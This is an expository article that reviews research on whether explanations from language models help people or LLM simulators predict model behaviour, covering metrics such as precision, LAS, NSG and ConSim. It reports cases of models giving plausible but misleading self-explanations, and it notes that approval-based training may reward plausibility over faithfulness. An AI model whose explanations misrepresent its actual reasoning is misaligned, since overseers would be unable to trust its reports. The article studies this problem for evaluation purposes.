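The husky model had learned to use the background, such as snow, rather than the animal, which a heatmap shows immediately. Three of the six methods significantly improved people's predictions on the leaves, but none did on the foxes, where the model was wrong about half of the images shown.

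Dividing makes the score depend on the starting point. Perfect predictions would score 1.6 for the huskies but only 1.3 for the leaves, so the two utilities are not directly comparable.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. A viewer cannot tell from a highlighted ear whether its length, shape or colour mattered. In support, Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted areas looked alike in both classes.

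They also compared utility with a common automatic measure of faithfulness, which works much like comprehensiveness but deletes pixels instead of words. For the huskies and leaves, some of the least useful methods scored among the highest on faithfulness. They compared only six methods, so the pattern is uncertain, but it gives no reason to use the faithfulness score instead of testing with people.

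### Eagles, penguins and pork

Heatmaps and lists of weights need some interpretation, but a language model can explain its answer in plain sentences. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such explanations help people correctly predict the model's answers to related questions. In one example, a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model will also answer "yes" for penguins. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

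A model's explanation can mislead even when every fact in it is correct. GPT-4 answered that a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. But when asked whether pork belly was hard to find in Casablanca, it answered "no".

Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions for each explanation. People then inferred the model's answer to each question from its original answer and explanation, or marked the question as one the explanation did not settle. Simulation precision is the share of settled questions on which they were right:

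precision = inferences that match the model's answers / questions that the explanation settles

A question about finding a café in Casablanca would be excluded, because the remarks about pork do not indicate how the model would answer it. If two questions about pork remain and the model's answer to one contradicts its explanation, precision is 0.5.

An explanation could score well on precision by settling very little. "Eagles can fly" would support correct predictions about eagles and nothing else. The researchers therefore also measured simulation generality, which is higher when the settled questions are more varied:

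generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of settled questions

One of the similarity measures divides the number of words two questions share by the number of different words in both, leaving out common words such as "is" and "to". The questions "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it difficult to find a pepperoni pizza in Casablanca?" share two of their eight different words, "find" and "Casablanca", so their similarity is 0.25 and their generality is 0.75. BLEU, another of these measures, compares questions with each other here, so it does not have to measure anyone's understanding.

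#### Making the inferences consistent

Annotators at first disagreed about which of the model's answers they could predict from an explanation. One explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans. Some annotators thought it was enough to predict whether the model would say turtles outlive sharks, since the model would presumably compare lifespans again, while others pointed out that it mentioned neither animal. The researchers therefore told annotators to infer an answer only if it followed logically from the explanation, though they could fill gaps with common knowledge. For example, from the explanation "Omnivores can use chopsticks", annotators could infer that the model would say pigs can use them, because pigs are omnivores.

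Annotators had to get at least nine of 11 questions right in a qualifying exam, and three of them judged each follow-up question. Their agreement was still only moderate on yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, with a kappa of about 0.50. Kappa was 0.27 on a second task, in which the model chose the better of two replies to an online post. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to make the inferences for that task, after finding that it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

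To check that precision could detect bad explanations, the researchers took questions the model had answered correctly and made it justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

| Explanation | StrategyQA | Choosing a reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reasoning before the answer | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5, explanation after the answer | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4, reasoning before the answer | 81.1% | 93.0% |
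| GPT-4, explanation after the answer | 83.9% | 91.5% |

Explanations written before the answer were no more precise overall than those written after it, although only explanations written first could have influenced the answer. When people wrote explanations for StrategyQA questions and then answered the follow-up questions themselves, their precision was 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4 on the same questions. Even people did not always answer as their explanations implied, so 100% may be an unrealistic target.

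Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people could predict the answers without explanations. Precision therefore shows how often readers would be right if they relied on an explanation, but not how much the explanation improved their predictions.

### What approval rewards

People also rated how plausible each StrategyQA explanation was, judging its facts and logic. For each question, the researchers correlated plausibility with precision across the four explanations in the table. The average correlation was 0.012 (0.021 by Spearman's rho), so more plausible explanations were no better at helping people predict the model.

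Noisy ratings cannot account for this. The annotators' plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388 with one another, which would shrink a true correlation to roughly √0.388, or 62%, of its size. Precision was noisy too, since each figure came from at most ten follow-up questions, but a strong correlation would still be visible despite both sources of noise. A more serious limit is that all four explanations came from two related models. If the comparison had included the forced justifications of rejected answers, plausibility and precision would probably have fallen together. The result applies to choosing among reasonably good explanations, which is the choice developers usually face.

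Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate outputs and training makes the ones they prefer more likely. If people prefer plausible explanations, this training will make explanations more plausible. But the correlation between plausibility and precision was only 0.012, so an explanation one standard deviation more plausible than average would be expected to be only about 0.01 standard deviations more precise. Chen and colleagues concluded that training on human approval may not fix misleading explanations, though they did not train a model to test this.

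They suggest training models directly for precision. A developer who did this would also have to track accuracy, because the model in the penguin example could become perfectly precise either by saying that some birds cannot fly or by wrongly answering that penguins can.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which used a language model to make the predictions, also found that fluent explanations were not always useful. Sentences that followed a fixed template were often more helpful.

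### Summaries and medical advice

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore divided explanations into small units and checked each one. If a model explains that its summary should include the key event and any quotations, those are two units. An explanation applies to a new article only if the article contains every unit. Precision is then

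precision = units that appear in the new output / units in the explanation

If the new summary mentions the event but quotes nobody, precision is 0.5.

Six students, three for each task, checked GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of news summaries and medical suggestions. The medical questions came from a Taiwanese health website.

| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the output | 0.52 | 0.81 |
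| | After the output | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | Before the output | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| | After the output | 0.26 | 0.59 |

A small change in a medical question can call for different advice. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but tell someone who has also started a high-caffeine supplement to stop taking it. An explanation of the first answer would give people little help in predicting the second.

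The method itself also worked less well on medical questions. GPT-4 Turbo divided the explanations into units, which the students judged correct for 96% of the news explanations but only 57% of the medical ones. It also wrote the new inputs, and the explanation applied to 74 of 76 new articles but only 52 of 90 new medical questions. Badly chosen units may therefore partly explain the low medical precision. When the researchers gave the model its earlier explanation to follow, precision rose to 1.00, so the measure can at least detect when a model does what it has described.

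The news result has a different weakness, because most people expect a summary to include the key event whether or not they have read an explanation. Limpijankit and colleagues had told the model to keep its news explanations general, and did not test what readers would have predicted without them. The students also checked whether units were present in the outputs instead of making predictions beforehand, so the study measured the model's consistency with its explanations more directly than what a reader would learn from them.

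### Seven follow-up questions for each answer

Hong and Roth added a comparison that Chen and colleagues' approach lacked. They chose 50 StrategyQA questions and wrote or generated seven follow-ups for each. Twenty-eight university students volunteered to predict GPT-4's answers to the follow-ups. In phase 1 they saw the original question and answer, and in phase 2 they also saw GPT-4's explanation. The measure was again the gain in accuracy, this time from phase 1 to phase 2.

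Three sets of follow-ups came from language models. The other four made specific kinds of change to the original question.

| Follow-up question | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Changes an assumption ("If France had a president and no king …") | 36% | 40% | 4 |
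| Adds context (the possible pet is a wild tiger) | 76% | 82% | 6 |
| Replaces a term ("car" becomes "sports car") | 76% | 80% | 4 |
| Changes a quantity ("all birds" becomes "some birds") | 82% | 84% | 2 |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% | 2.0 |

The measured effect of explanations varied with the type of question. People's predictions were slightly less accurate with explanations on GPT-3.5's questions, but six points more accurate on questions made by adding context. There were only 100 questions of each type, so chance could explain these differences. The overall gain was about 14 more correct predictions in 700, or 2 points. If the predictions were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points, so the experiment does not establish that the explanations helped people at all.

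Participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, much more than their accuracy did. Their written reasons suggest why. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the follow-up, for example, that school lunch programmes serve only eligible students. In other cases, a convincing detail misled people. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

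#### Language models in the participants' place

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two LLM judges and found much larger gains. GPT-3.5 gained about 30 points on average from explanations that came before the answer and 32 from those that came after it. GPT-4.1, a stronger model, gained 15 and 16 points. It already predicted many answers correctly in phase 1, which left less room to improve.

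These gains are not comparable with people's. The volunteers had to guess every time, but the judges could decline, and the researchers counted this as a wrong answer. A judge's accuracy is therefore

accuracy = share of questions it answers × accuracy on those questions

On one set of follow-up questions about GPT-4's answers, the explanations raised the share that GPT-3.5 answered from 44% to 77%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered only rose from 81% to 85%. Its accuracy across all the questions rose from 36% to 66%. Answering more often would have produced about 27 of those 30 points even with no change in its accuracy on answered questions. If a coin toss had decided every question it declined, the gain would have been about 14 points.

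The type of follow-up affected the judges too. For the explanations GPT-4 gave after its answers, GPT-3.5's gain ranged from 22 points on follow-ups with added context, where people had gained most, to 39 points on those written by Llama 3.3. GPT-4.1 did best with other types. Explanations also made both judges less likely to repeat the model's original answer, especially when that answer had been wrong. But in both phases, the LLM judge's predictions matched people's on only about 60% of the questions they had both answered.

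### Understanding more than the next output

People may need to do more than predict a model. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 32 papers that tested people's understanding with quantitative measures. Each measured whether people knew the right answer, knew what the model would output, or could tell when the model was wrong. A doctor mostly needs the right answer, while a refused loan applicant may want to show that the bank's model made a mistake.

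A person can have one of these abilities without the other. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula and others did not. The model appeared to use either two features of an apartment or eight, but its price estimates were the same in every condition.

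People who saw a formula with two features were the best at predicting the model's price estimates. But they were no more likely than other participants to follow those estimates when doing so would have made their own more accurate. People who saw a formula were also worse at noticing when the model badly overpriced an unusual apartment, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out what was unusual, so the formulas may have given people too much to look at. A researcher who used only a prediction test would have chosen the two-feature formula and missed the problem.

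Prediction can also be too hard a test. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), 173 people studied models that detect fake hotel reviews. They could edit a review and watch the model's output change, but no explanation significantly improved their predictions, even for a simple model that adds up a weight for each word. Their predictions were right 53% to 61% of the time.

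Participants also tried to edit reviews to make the model less confident in its original output, and one kind of explanation clearly helped. Arora and colleagues had trained a simple model to imitate a more complex one, and showed people the words that the simple model weighted most heavily. On later reviews without explanations, these participants reduced the complex model's confidence by 24 points on average, compared with 9 points for people who had never seen explanations. Yet they predicted its outputs correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 57% for people who had never seen explanations. They had learned which words moved the model's output in each direction, but not how all the words in a review combined to determine it. That partial knowledge may be the useful part for someone who wants to know what to change on a loan application.

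### The price of a reliable answer

Detecting a modest gain takes many predictions. Suppose one group predicts a model correctly 60% of the time without explanations and another 65% of the time with them. Researchers would need about 1,500 independent predictions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. Hase and Bansal had between 179 and 320 predictions for each figure in their table. Several predictions from one person also provide less information than the same number from different people, so the number needed may be higher. Testing the same people with and without explanations can reduce that number, but it risks practice effects.

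Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one model at about $50, for roughly 30 people who each spent five to eight minutes on the task. Arora and colleagues' sessions lasted 90 minutes, and the study cost about $4,000. Participants are also hard to reuse. Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed a new worker for every test, because anyone who had already taken part was familiar with Vicki's behavior.

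A developer who changes a model every week cannot easily repeat such a study each time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes how researchers have responded by having language models make the predictions instead of people.

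## Replacing the human reader with a language model

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested explanations in 24,560 combinations of dataset, model, method and prompt for about $7. Testing that many with people would cost over $1.2 million at the price Colin and colleagues paid. The ConSim experiments were cheap because GPT-4o-mini made the predictions in place of people. Researchers call a language model used this way a simulator.

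A simulator starts each test afresh, so experimenters can reuse it without the practice effects that complicate studies with people. But it has a great deal of prior knowledge, and it may use an explanation differently from the way a person would. Poché and colleagues see simulators as an approximation that can show which human studies are worth paying for, not as a replacement for those studies.

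### When the explanation contains the answer

Hase and Bansal never explained the outputs that people had to predict. This rule is hard to follow with free-text explanations, which usually describe a single output. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gave the simulator the explanation of the output it was predicting, then corrected for leakage, which occurs when an explanation reveals the answer.

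One of their questions asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion" as the options. A model's explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". Anyone could pick the model's answer from that sentence without reading the question. But explanations that leak the answer like this are too common to discard. By the simulator's estimate, about 85% of human-written explanations for these common-sense questions leaked the answer, as did about 97% of those in *e-SNLI*.

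Hase and colleagues trained a small language model, T5-Base, to predict the outputs of the model being explained. It predicts each output three times:

1. from the input and the explanation
2. from the input alone
3. from the explanation alone

If the third prediction is right, the explanation counts as leaking. The first two give the explanation's effect, which is 1 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) gives the two groups equal weight:

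LAS = ½ × (average effect of leaking explanations + average effect of non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, and they raise the simulator's accuracy on their examples from 80% to 100%. The other ten lower it from 60% to 50%. Overall accuracy rises by 17 points, but LAS is only ½ × (20 − 10), or 5 points. LAS becomes imprecise when nearly all explanations leak, because the few that don't still determine half the score.

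The table gives results for the sentence pairs in *e-SNLI*, with 95% margins of error for LAS.

| Source of the explanations | Simulator's accuracy with them | LAS (points) | BLEU (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 ± 2.0 | |
| Model that explains without using its answer | 93.7% | −15.8 ± 1.8 | 19.5 |
| Model that answers, then explains the answer | 99.97% | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 19.4 |
| Model that explains first and answers from the explanation | 93.9% | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 20.0 |
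| Model that explains every possible answer, then chooses one | 99.8% | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 20.9 |

The four models' BLEU scores are within 1.5 points of each other, but their LAS scores differ by more than 22. The BLEU scores did not show that one model's explanations were misleading the simulator.

To check the simulator, three of the researchers made the same predictions for 600 examples, giving 1,800 responses. They agreed with it fairly well on which explanations leaked (a rank correlation of 0.53), but less well on whether an explanation helped (0.29). Of the 159 explanations that helped the simulator, only 50 helped the researchers. Most of the others made no difference to them, often because they could already predict the output from the input. The simulator was better than the researchers at predicting models' outputs, and worse at predicting people's answers, by about 13 points on average.

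Crowd workers also rated some of the explanations. Their ratings did not track LAS well, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

An automatic simulator can also be used during training, where using people would be impractical. Hase and colleagues trained models to write explanations that helped the simulator, with a penalty for leakage. With the more stable of their two training methods, only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

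### A benchmark where no explanation helped

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for comparing explanation methods on the same questions. It uses yes-or-no questions with no agreed answer, to stop a simulator from scoring well just by knowing the subject. The questions cover 12 topics, such as moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and power seeking. A program generated the questions by filling five blanks in a template, and the test questions included phrases that had not appeared before.

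Two small open models each answered about 90,000 training questions and 9,000 test questions. For each test question, GPT-4 received the ten most similar training questions, the model's answers to them and explanations of those answers. It received no explanation of the answer it had to predict, so an explanation could not leak that answer.

GPT-4 predicted the probability that the model would answer "yes". If the model's real probability is y and the prediction is p, the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

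error = y × log(y / p) + (1 − y) × log((1 − y) / (1 − p))

A perfect prediction has an error of 0. If the model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.8 and GPT-4 predicts 0.6, the error is about 0.09 using natural logarithms, which is close to the averages in the table.

| What GPT-4 saw in addition to the answers | Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) | Vicuna (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
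| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a clearly different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own step-by-step explanation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Word weights from the model's attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Word weights from Integrated Gradients, an attribution method | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Mills and colleagues concluded that no method beat the control without explanations. The only difference in a method's favour was 0.01, which they did not count as an improvement. GPT-4's predictions improved when they gave it explanations they knew to be true, so it could use a good explanation. The problem therefore seems to have been the explanations themselves, at least for these two models. Models this small may be poor at explaining themselves.

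### How much of the gap an explanation closes

Larger models produced a more favourable result. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested the self-explanations of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned records from seven datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave.

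The researchers paired each question with another real record that differed in at most two features, for example a patient of a different age, which gave 7,000 pairs. Using real records avoids implausible inputs, such as the medically inconsistent cancer patients that an earlier method generated. Five simulators saw the first question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to the second question, both with and without seeing its explanation.

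The same gain is harder to achieve when the simulator already predicts well, so Mayne and colleagues divided the gain by the largest gain possible. They call the result normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third. A rise from 0.91 to 0.94 also gives one third. NSG is a net figure, so explanations that correct 20 predictions out of 100 and make 10 others wrong get the same score as explanations that correct 10 and make none wrong.

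Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 37%). NSG varied by subject, averaging 43% across the models for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

In one such dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five simulators to the wrong prediction. About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model.

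Some wrong predictions were unavoidable because a model may give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues asked two of the models every question repeatedly to estimate the highest NSG that any explanation could reach. For Qwen3-32B, the limit was 78% and its explanations reached 36%. For Gemma 3 27B, the limit was 91% and its explanations reached 35%. Randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100% in both cases.

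### Explanations borrowed from another model

A plausible explanation might help a simulator regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. The table compares the resulting NSG for the three strongest models in each family.

| Model family | With its own explanations | With another model's explanations |
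|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations were consistently better than explanations from another model, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outside observer lacks. In an online summary, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that a model may have learned about its own tendencies during training, without being able to inspect its reasoning.

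However, the advantage is small. Borrowed explanations produced about nine tenths of the gain, although the models that wrote them had no information about the other model except its answer. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reasons that many capable models would give for the same answer. These reasons help a simulator as long as the model being explained decides in the usual way. For example, most models would probably mention income or debt to explain why a bank refused a loan, and a simulator that relied on this would be wrong about a bank that decides by postcode.

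### Behaviour that nobody expected

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, went looking for behaviour of that unusual kind. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times each.
2. A second language model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
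3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Another language model checks how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

One prompt contained the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9, and got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses (87%). When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error occurred in one of 30 responses (3%). With the names "upper" and "lower", it occurred in 57%. Adding a comment that explained what each input did reduced the error rate only to 73%.

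Gemma had evidently relied on what the names suggested, even though its step-by-step working was correct. The agent established this by experiment, so nobody had to judge whether the explanation sounded right. Each investigation typically cost $1 to $2.

Karvonen and colleagues then used the experiments to test other ways of explaining a model. They wrote claims that a certain edit would change a certain behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were plausible because the agent had considered them worth testing.

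Three simulators judged 1,294 claims about Gemma, first from the conversation alone and then with tools that read Gemma's activations (the numbers its network computes while processing text). The table gives each simulator's AUC for telling true claims from false ones, where guessing would give 0.5.

| What the simulator could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
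| Also an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Also a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Also a sparse autoencoder, which splits them into labelled features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the simulators, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues found such a statement in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only three of 479 true claims. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies of models that researchers had trained to hide something. In such models, the hidden behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept absent from the prompt, which makes it easier to spot.

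### Helping weak simulators and hurting strong ones

Karvonen and colleagues also tested self-explanations. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to write explanations like those from the CHIVE investigations. Five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then judged claims with and without the explanations.

The models' explanations did not help before training. After training, they helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained explanations contained confident claims that specific edits would change the behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. The strong simulators already predicted well from the conversation, so a wrong explanation could make their predictions worse. A researcher who used only a weak simulator would have reported that the training worked.

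Mayne and colleagues did not test any tools like these three, so the tools' failure does not contradict their findings. The two studies do disagree about self-explanations, which improved predictions for all 18 models in Mayne and colleagues' study but for neither untrained model in Karvonen and colleagues' study. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks account for this difference, since Mayne and colleagues studied decisions about structured records, while CHIVE collects odd behaviour in open-ended conversations.

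This is plausible for two reasons. A patient record has a short list of features, so an explanation that mentions age is directly relevant when the next patient differs in age. A long conversation could change in many more ways, and an explanation of Gemma's mistake probably wouldn't mention the names of the inputs unless its writer already suspected that the names caused it. CHIVE also selects behaviour that a language model failed to predict, which excludes many cases where the obvious reason is the true one. The success of borrowed explanations suggests that obvious reasons produced most of the gain that Mayne and colleagues measured.

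The choice of simulators may also matter. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that more capable simulators were available, and that these might predict better without explanations or benefit more from them. But the choice of simulators cannot be the whole answer, because untrained self-explanations did not help even the weak simulators in the CHIVE study.

The two studies also differ on self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect each model's behaviour. After training on the same data, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. Both studies could be right, because Karvonen and colleagues tested yes-or-no predictions after training, while Mayne and colleagues tested explanations without training. Running the same models and simulators on both kinds of task would show how much the task matters. So far, the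 evidence for self-explanations is good when they cover routine decisions about a few named features, but poor when they cover surprising behaviour.

### Better prose and worse predictions

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth tested the effect of wording. Three small models answered 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same Wikipedia passage. GPT-5 mini saw the passage and a model's answer to the first question, then predicted that model's answer to the second, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

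For some explanations, an attribution method found the parts of a passage that most influenced an answer. In one condition, a program inserted these parts into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another, GPT-4o-mini turned them into one fluent sentence, with instructions to add nothing. The table gives the gains in the percentage of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

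| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word or phrase, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution evidence rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The model's own explanation, written after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The model's own reasoning, written before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

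The fluent version produced only a small fraction of the sentence template's gain. A concise paraphrase may drop details that the quoted sentence preserves. With DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator, the gain from rewriting for Llama was even smaller, at 0.6 points.

Reasoning written before the answer helped the simulator most, but much of the information in it was about the passage rather than the model. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The simulator then correctly predicted that the model would give no founding date for the Office of Eastern Medicine. A careful reader of the passage could have made the same prediction without knowing anything about the model.

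Hong and Roth measured this by giving the simulator one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy by 24.0 points on Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the gain therefore did not depend on which model the reasoning came from. Mayne and colleagues had similarly found that borrowed explanations helped.

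### Predicting the outputs without any explanation

In September 2026, Poché and new co-authors repeated and extended the ConSim experiments for *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. The experiments use models that sort texts into classes, such as predicting a person's occupation from a short biography. A simulator receives a description of the task and 20 texts with the model's outputs, then predicts the model's outputs for 20 new texts. Explanations may accompany the description or the examples, but never the new texts.

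Half of the texts are ones that the model classified wrongly. A simulator that always gave the correct class would therefore score 0.5. Yet on several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when they had seen only the task description and the names of the classes, with no examples and no explanations. If a is the share of the model's correct outputs that a simulator predicts and b is the share of its errors, then

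score = 0.5 × a + 0.5 × b

Even if a is 1, a score of 0.7 requires b to be at least 0.4, so the simulators predicted at least 40% of the model's mistakes without seeing any of its outputs.

Balancing right and wrong outputs, as Hase and Bansal also did, works if the predictor's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. But when the predictor is also a language model, both can get the same texts wrong, and the predictor can then predict the model's mistake by making the same one.

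Explanations added little to these scores. Three of the four simulators scored slightly higher with them, while Llama 3.1 8B scored lower. The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference. For a model that distinguishes dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another offered "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as signs that a person was not a dentist. The simulators' average score was 0.712 with both explanations.

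The researchers propose a "shortcut hypothesis", that simulators mostly classify the texts themselves and make little use of the explanations. The explanations may also have contained little information that the simulators did not already have, and the experiments cannot fully separate the two possibilities. In support of the hypothesis, explanations helped most where classifying was hardest, as in telling anger from annoyance. Instructing a simulator to imitate the model, even when its own classification would differ, generally lowered its score.

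#### Hiding the names of the classes

To block the shortcut, one version of ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0". A simulator then cannot answer "surgeon" from its own reading of a biography alone, because it first has to learn which label means surgeon.

This change lets explanations score well without showing how the model works. The researchers invented an explanation method that only names the predicted class, for example by linking "Class_0" to "surgeon". This gives the simulator the label's meaning but no information about how the model recognises surgeons. The method still outperformed every real one. Removing class names from the explanations would not solve the problem, since words like "operating theatre" would also reveal what the label means.

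The researchers recommend several changes to such tests:

- include more of the model's errors, which are more specific to the model than its correct outputs
- include an explanation that only leaks the label, and check that real methods beat it
- use several simulators, report the results for each and favour the more capable ones
- repeat the test often enough for stable results, and report the size of effects as well as their significance
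- choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator cannot solve from what it already knows

Including more errors will help less when the simulator makes the same errors as the model. But researchers should not keep only the texts that the simulator got wrong when it had no explanations, because with two classes, any change in its predictions on those texts would look like an improvement.

More capable simulators leave less room for explanations to help. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, the stronger simulator correctly predicted 63% of answers to questions with added context before it saw an explanation, compared with 41% for the weaker one.

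The simulators in the 2026 ConSim experiments had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before predicting. Their training data probably also included these well-known datasets. Larger simulators may use explanations better, but they may also need them even less.

### Whether a simulator's gain carries over to people

Mayne and colleagues introduce their metric as a test of whether self-explanations "help people predict" a model's behaviour. But their experiments used only language models as predictors, so they did not test whether people would gain as much.

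Direct comparisons between simulators and people have had mixed results. Poché and colleagues cite a 2024 study by De Bona and colleagues in which simulators tended to support the same conclusions as human participants. Mills and colleagues found GPT-4's results broadly consistent with people's, but they saw enough disagreement to advise against replacing human evaluation. In Hong and Roth's January 2026 study, however, explanations helped simulators far more than they helped people, partly because only the simulators could decline to answer.

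The gain from an explanation depends partly on what the reader already knows. A language model that has read about lenders who discriminate by postcode might guess the bank's rule from a few decisions. An explanation that stated the rule would then barely improve the model's predictions, although a refused applicant could learn a lot from it. A language model can also understate the gain by ignoring an explanation that a person would have read carefully.

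A simulator can also overestimate how well people understand a model. It can compare 20 examples and a long explanation without forgetting any of them, whereas some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember what they had learned. A detail in the middle of a long chain of reasoning may help a simulator even if a person would miss it.

If a simulator's predictions improve and the researchers have ruled out leakage, the explanation probably contains usable information. When borrowed explanations work almost as well, much of that information is about the task, and only the rest can be about the particular model. The improvement also doesn't show that people would find and use the information. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret. Mills and colleagues showed that their simulator could benefit from a true explanation, so their negative result is more informative than one without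 that check.

To find out when simulators can stand in for people, researchers could give both the same prediction test with many kinds of explanation and compare how much each kind helps people with how much it helps the simulators. They could not rely on agreement between individual predictions alone, because a simulator and a person can make similar predictions and still benefit from different explanations. They would also have to test different groups of people, since a simulator that matches loan officers may not match loan applicants.
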